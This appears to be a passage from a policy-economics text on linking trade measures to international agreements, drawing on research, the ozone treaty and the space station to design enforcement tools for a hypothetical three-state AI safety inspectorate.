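In *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*, Limão (2002) asks whether linking trade to environmental policy strengthens cooperation on both. In the model, two identical countries trade with each other, and their factories produce pollution that may cross the border. Each country is tempted to set its tariffs too high and its pollution taxes too low. As in the earlier repeated games, only the threat of retaliation holds them to their promises. Limão compares agreements that limit retaliation to the area of the breach with agreements that allow it in either area or both.

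If the two policies are independent, linking them strengthens cooperation on one but weakens it on the other. Using the threat of a trade conflict to enforce higher pollution taxes leaves less of that threat to keep tariffs down, so tariffs rise. The earlier example in which trade supported safety avoided this loss because the trade agreement had more deterrence than it needed.

Linkage can improve both policies if a government gains less from breaking both promises at once than the sum of what it would gain from breaking each one alone. In Limão's model, this happens when a higher tariff makes a higher pollution tax more worthwhile, because raising the tariff and cutting the pollution tax then work against each other. This condition requires pollution that crosses borders, governments that care enough about it, and import-competing industries with little political power.

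Spagnolo (1999), in *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, studies countries that face several policy issues and have to enforce their own agreements. When the issues are separate, a single agreement covering all of them lets the countries use spare deterrence from one issue to enforce cooperation on another. Linking also increases total deterrence when the issues are substitutes, but reduces it when they are complements.

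This is compatible with Limão's finding that linkage helps when policies are complements, because Limão's term describes the policies a government sets, while Spagnolo's describes the benefits it receives. Both results rest on Spagnolo's point about firms, that a second gain from cheating can add less than the first.

These results bear on whether trade law should limit retaliation across issues. Under World Trade Organization rules, a government that retaliates should start in the sector where the breach occurred. It may retaliate under a different agreement only if the matter is serious and retaliation under the same agreement would be impractical or ineffective. Spagnolo's result implies that such limits lower welfare when issues are separate, because they leave some deterrence unused. The limits may help when issues are complements, and Spagnolo suggests that countries might then do better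 to delegate the issues to independent agencies whose aims differ from the government's. In the AI dialogue between the United States and China, by contrast, the same officials handle both AI and tariffs.

Limits on retaliation can also leave a small country with no useful response. Limão mentions that Ecuador won permission to ignore its intellectual property obligations to the European Union in a dispute over bananas. Ecuador bought too little from Europe for its tariffs to do much harm. Corland might be in the same position against Arden.

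The students in Lausanne often failed to drop links that hurt them, which is a practical argument for some limits on linking, even where such limits are wasteful in the models. Steel and inspections also look like independent issues, so linking them would probably only shift deterrence from one to the other. A chip tariff and a limit on training runs both affect the cost of building AI, so they could reinforce or undermine each other, and neither model shows which.

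### Voting to link in the laboratory

A threat to restrict trade with outsiders is more effective when more countries join in making it. William Nordhaus's calculations, in which small tariffs held together a large climate coalition, assumed that outsiders would not retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, argue that a promise not to retaliate would not be credible. If outsiders do retaliate, linkage at best creates two stable outcomes, in which either everyone joins or nobody does. With N countries, joining pays only if the number of others that join is more than

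(N − 1)/2 + f/(2v)

where f is what a country gains by not contributing to the public good, and v is the value of free trade with one partner. This is always more than half of the other countries, so a country that has no idea what the others will do is safer staying out.

Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with 600 students at two German universities, who played in groups of five. A student who didn't contribute gained 3. Free trade with each partner was worth 3 in some groups, where joining was worthwhile if at least three others joined, and 1 in the rest, where all four others had to join. Each group played 25 rounds. Trade didn't depend on contributing in the first five, and before each later set of five the students voted on whether it should.

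In some groups, one vote was enough to impose the link on everyone, and nobody had to contribute. In others, linking required three votes when trade was more valuable and four when it was less valuable, and everyone who voted for it had to contribute. The table covers these 400 students.

| Value of trade | Voting rule | Groups that linked, first vote | Groups that linked, last vote | Contributions after last vote, linked | Contributions after last vote, not linked |
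|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | One vote | 80% | 80% | 94% | 17% |
| High | Majority, with commitment | 50% | 95% | 99% | 36% |
| Low | One vote | 100% | 75% | 72% | 18% |
| Low | Majority, with commitment | 40% | 75% | 100% | 25% |

Groups in which one student could impose the link tried it sooner but failed more often. In 15 of 18 cases, a group that had failed either gave up the link or kept it and failed again. Groups with the majority rule earned more overall when trade was less valuable, but the difference was not significant when trade was more valuable, because those groups took longer to try linking.

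The remaining 200 students needed a majority to link but did not have to contribute afterwards, and they did no better than groups where one vote was enough. The published version, *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2022), concludes that success requires both a majority and a commitment by that majority.

Because the groups chose whether to link the issues, the more cooperative ones may have chosen linkage more often, which would exaggerate its effect on contributions. The experiment also guaranteed free trade whenever the issues were separate, so it shows how linkage can raise contributions to a public good, but not what happens when a trade dispute starts on its own and spreads.

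### The ozone treaty's trade ban and fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), and bans trade in them between members and non-members. It could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of estimated world consumption of these chemicals in 1986. Barrett and Dannenberg see this as a real example of a trade restriction combined with an entry threshold. They cite research by Ulrich Wagner showing that, because of the trade ban, early ratifications led other countries to ratify.

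The ban did not satisfy developing countries that expected to need cheap refrigeration. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. Its budget for the first three years was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty by 2009.

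The Montreal Protocol linked ozone protection to trade only narrowly. A country that stayed out lost trade in CFCs and some products made with them, but not in steel or wheat. A dispute over steel therefore gave members no reason under the treaty to stop protecting the ozone layer. The treaty's fund paid for specific conversion costs under agreed rules, which left less room to demand unrelated favours. Even so, Limão notes that some of the treaty's trade measures conflicted with world trade rules.

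The treaty also had advantages that an AI agreement may lack. A small number of companies made most CFCs, substitutes became available fairly quickly, and the United States expected to benefit from cuts even if other countries did little. The trade ban and the fund probably widened membership, but they did not have to overcome a strong desire among the leading producers to keep making CFCs.

### The space station after February 2022

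The International Space Station, run jointly by the United States, Russia, Europe, Japan and Canada, shows how cooperation can survive without a strict rule to protect it. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments imposed heavy sanctions and much of their space cooperation with Russia ended, but the station partnership continued.

| Joint work | What happened in 2022 | What each side needed |
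|---|---|---|
| Running the station | Continued | Russian engines kept it in orbit, and the American side supplied much of its power |
| Flights to the station | Continued, with an agreement in July to exchange seats | Each wanted a way to keep its own crew aboard if its spacecraft could not fly |
| Soyuz launches from French Guiana | Russia withdrew its staff in February | Europe needed the rockets, and Russia earned money from them |
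| ExoMars, a European rover with a Russian landing system | Europe suspended the joint mission in March and ended it in July | Each could abandon the mission without endangering a crew |
| Russian rocket engines for American companies | Russia stopped deliveries in March | American companies had engines in stock or could look for replacements |

In April 2022 Dmitry Rogozin, then head of the Russian space agency, said that normal cooperation on the International Space Station depended on the West lifting its sanctions. Russia stayed even though the West kept the sanctions in place. Rogozin's successor announced in July that Russia would leave after 2024, but in 2023 Russia agreed to take part until 2028.

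The station's founding agreement lets a partner leave with one year's notice, so it did not require Russia to stay. Mutual dependence better explains why the station continued. All the projects in the table involved the same governments and the same quarrel, but most of the work that either side could drop without losing the whole project ended. Russia also had no other station, and both countries had crew members aboard. Rules did help in one way, as NASA said that new American export controls would still allow civil space cooperation.

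Dependence protects cooperation only if it is mutual, because a member that others need but that does not need them has leverage over them. Arden and Brevia could copy the station by building a joint testing centre that needs chips from Arden and electricity from Brevia. Each could then shut the centre down but would need the other to run it. The drawback is that the whole centre would close if a quarrel became serious enough for either side to accept losing it.

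### Using trade to defend safety, but not the reverse

A link can work in only one direction. The three states could agree that a member may answer a breach of safety rules with tariffs, but may not answer a tariff by suspending inspections. International law already bars states from suspending some obligations in retaliation. A state that retaliates against another's breach must still respect the safety of the other state's diplomats, and a treaty could give inspectors similar protection.

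In the earlier example of a harmful link, a shock raised the gain from breaking a trade agreement to 3, and inspections ended along with trade. With a one-way link, Brevia would still break the trade agreement, but inspections would continue, because also breaking the safety agreement would gain Brevia another 1 and lose it another 1.5. The drawback is weaker protection for trade, which a two-way link can save from some smaller shocks. Inspections must also be able to survive alone, because the threat of ending trade deters no one once trade has ended.

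A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, also uses economic penalties to protect safety. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI far more capable than people. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. According to MIRI's explanation, the coalition would respond to dangerous development first with sanctions, then with cyber operations, and finally by seizing or disabling hardware.

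### Eight tools for the inspectorate

Separating safety from other disputes takes more than a promise to do so. The table lists eight tools and the kinds of damage each can limit.

| Tool | Withholding for a concession | Retaliation spreading to safety | Deals to tolerate a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits fixed in advance | Leaves less to bargain over | Protects the benefits | Little effect |
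| Contributions in escrow | Protects money already paid in | Protects money already paid in | Little effect |
| Assessed dues | Makes non-payment plain | Little effect | Little effect |
| Substitutes for any one member | Reduce the harm | Reduce the harm | Little effect |
| Entry threshold | Affects holdouts before the start | Little effect | Little effect |
| Graduated responses | Make it cost more | Keep the response in proportion | Help if the responses are automatic |
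| Separate forum for disputes | Little effect | Keeps other complaints out | Little effect |
| Ban on secret side deals | Little effect | Little effect | Makes them riskier |

If Arden offers computing time in return for inspections, the treaty can state how many hours Brevia will receive each year and allow a suspension only when the inspectorate finds a breach. Arden then cannot cut the supply over a steel dispute without breaking the safety agreement. But a fixed amount may become too expensive if chips run short, so the treaty would need regular reviews, each of which would reopen the bargaining. MIRI proposes giving members access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work, but it also sees that access as a reason to join.

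Escrow means giving money to a neutral third party that releases it on agreed terms. If each state paid a year's budget in advance, the inspectorate could keep working for a year after a member stopped paying. Members could also deposit a bond and lose it if they blocked inspections. In the earlier holdout over steel, Brevia could hold out for eight months, while Arden would lose as much by waiting six months as by conceding. If Brevia also lost 0.25 from its bond each month, it could hold out for only four months, so Arden could outlast it. Escrow ties up money and cannot hold visas or access to a data centre. The states would also need a holder that would not freeze the money during a dispute.

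Assessed dues are payments set by a formula, for example one based on each member's income. They prevent yearly arguments over shares and turn a missed payment into a debt. The ozone fund bases its contributions on the United Nations' formula, and MIRI wants wealthier members to help lower-income ones with costs. But a member can still refuse to pay. The United States ran up large debts to the United Nations in the 1990s, partly because Congress tied payment to a dispute over abortion. It later paid much of the money in return for reforms and a lower share of the budget. A formula also favours members whose economies have grown since it was agreed.

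Substitutes include spare inspectors, satellite monitoring and laboratories in several countries. Scholefield and colleagues describe proposals for national AI safety institutes to accept one another's test results and for regional institutes to help states that have none. But an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on its own country's models, so other institutes could not fully replace it.

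When the benefit is public, another drawback of substitutes is that they may prolong a suspension, unless the party that suspends also loses a bond or some other benefit. Suppose substitutes replace half of the safety lost when Brevia suspends its contribution. The suspension is then less dangerous, and Arden could wait 12 months instead of six before losing as much as it would by conceding. But Brevia also benefits from the substitutes, so its own loss falls from 3 a year to 0.5, and it could hold out for four years.

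An entry threshold states how many members must join before anyone has to contribute. With the earlier payoffs for the three-state inspectorate, each state gets 3 if all contribute. If only two do, they get 1 each and the outsider gets 4. With a threshold of two, Brevia would do better to stay out and let the others contribute. With a threshold of three, it would get nothing if it refused, so it has a reason to join, but it can also hold out for a steel concession before signing. A threshold of two combined with a trade penalty of more than 1 for outsiders would remove both problems, provided that Arden and Corland were willing to impose the penalty.

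Graduated responses start small and grow if a breach continues. The inspectorate could fine Brevia for a late report, suspend its computing time after two weeks without inspections, and allow tariffs after two months. A minor lapse is then less likely to end the agreement. But Brevia might decide the fine is worth paying, and a secret training run could advance while the members were still on the early steps. The treaty could let members skip those steps if they found a serious violation.

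The MIRI draft also requires a state that wants to leave to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters and other means of building the forbidden systems. Brevia could not quit over a tariff and immediately use its chips for a forbidden project without breaking the treaty. However, some states might refuse to join because they would have to give up so much to leave.

With separate forums, a trade panel would hear the steel complaint and the inspectorate would hear only complaints about inspections. This works only if the trade panel can settle the dispute. The World Trade Organization's appeals body stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. If Brevia has nowhere else to take its complaint, it will be more tempted to use the inspections as leverage. Separation also rules out some useful deals that combine trade and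 safety, so the three states might allow trade negotiators to offer rewards for safety but forbid them to suspend inspections.

A ban on secret side deals would require Arden and Brevia to show Corland any agreement that affects how they apply the safety rules. Similarly, under the United Nations Charter, a member cannot rely on an unregistered treaty before a United Nations body. A ban cannot stop two ministers from reaching an understanding in private, and it may expose trade terms that the two states have good reason to keep confidential. The ban would work better if all three states also saw every inspection report.
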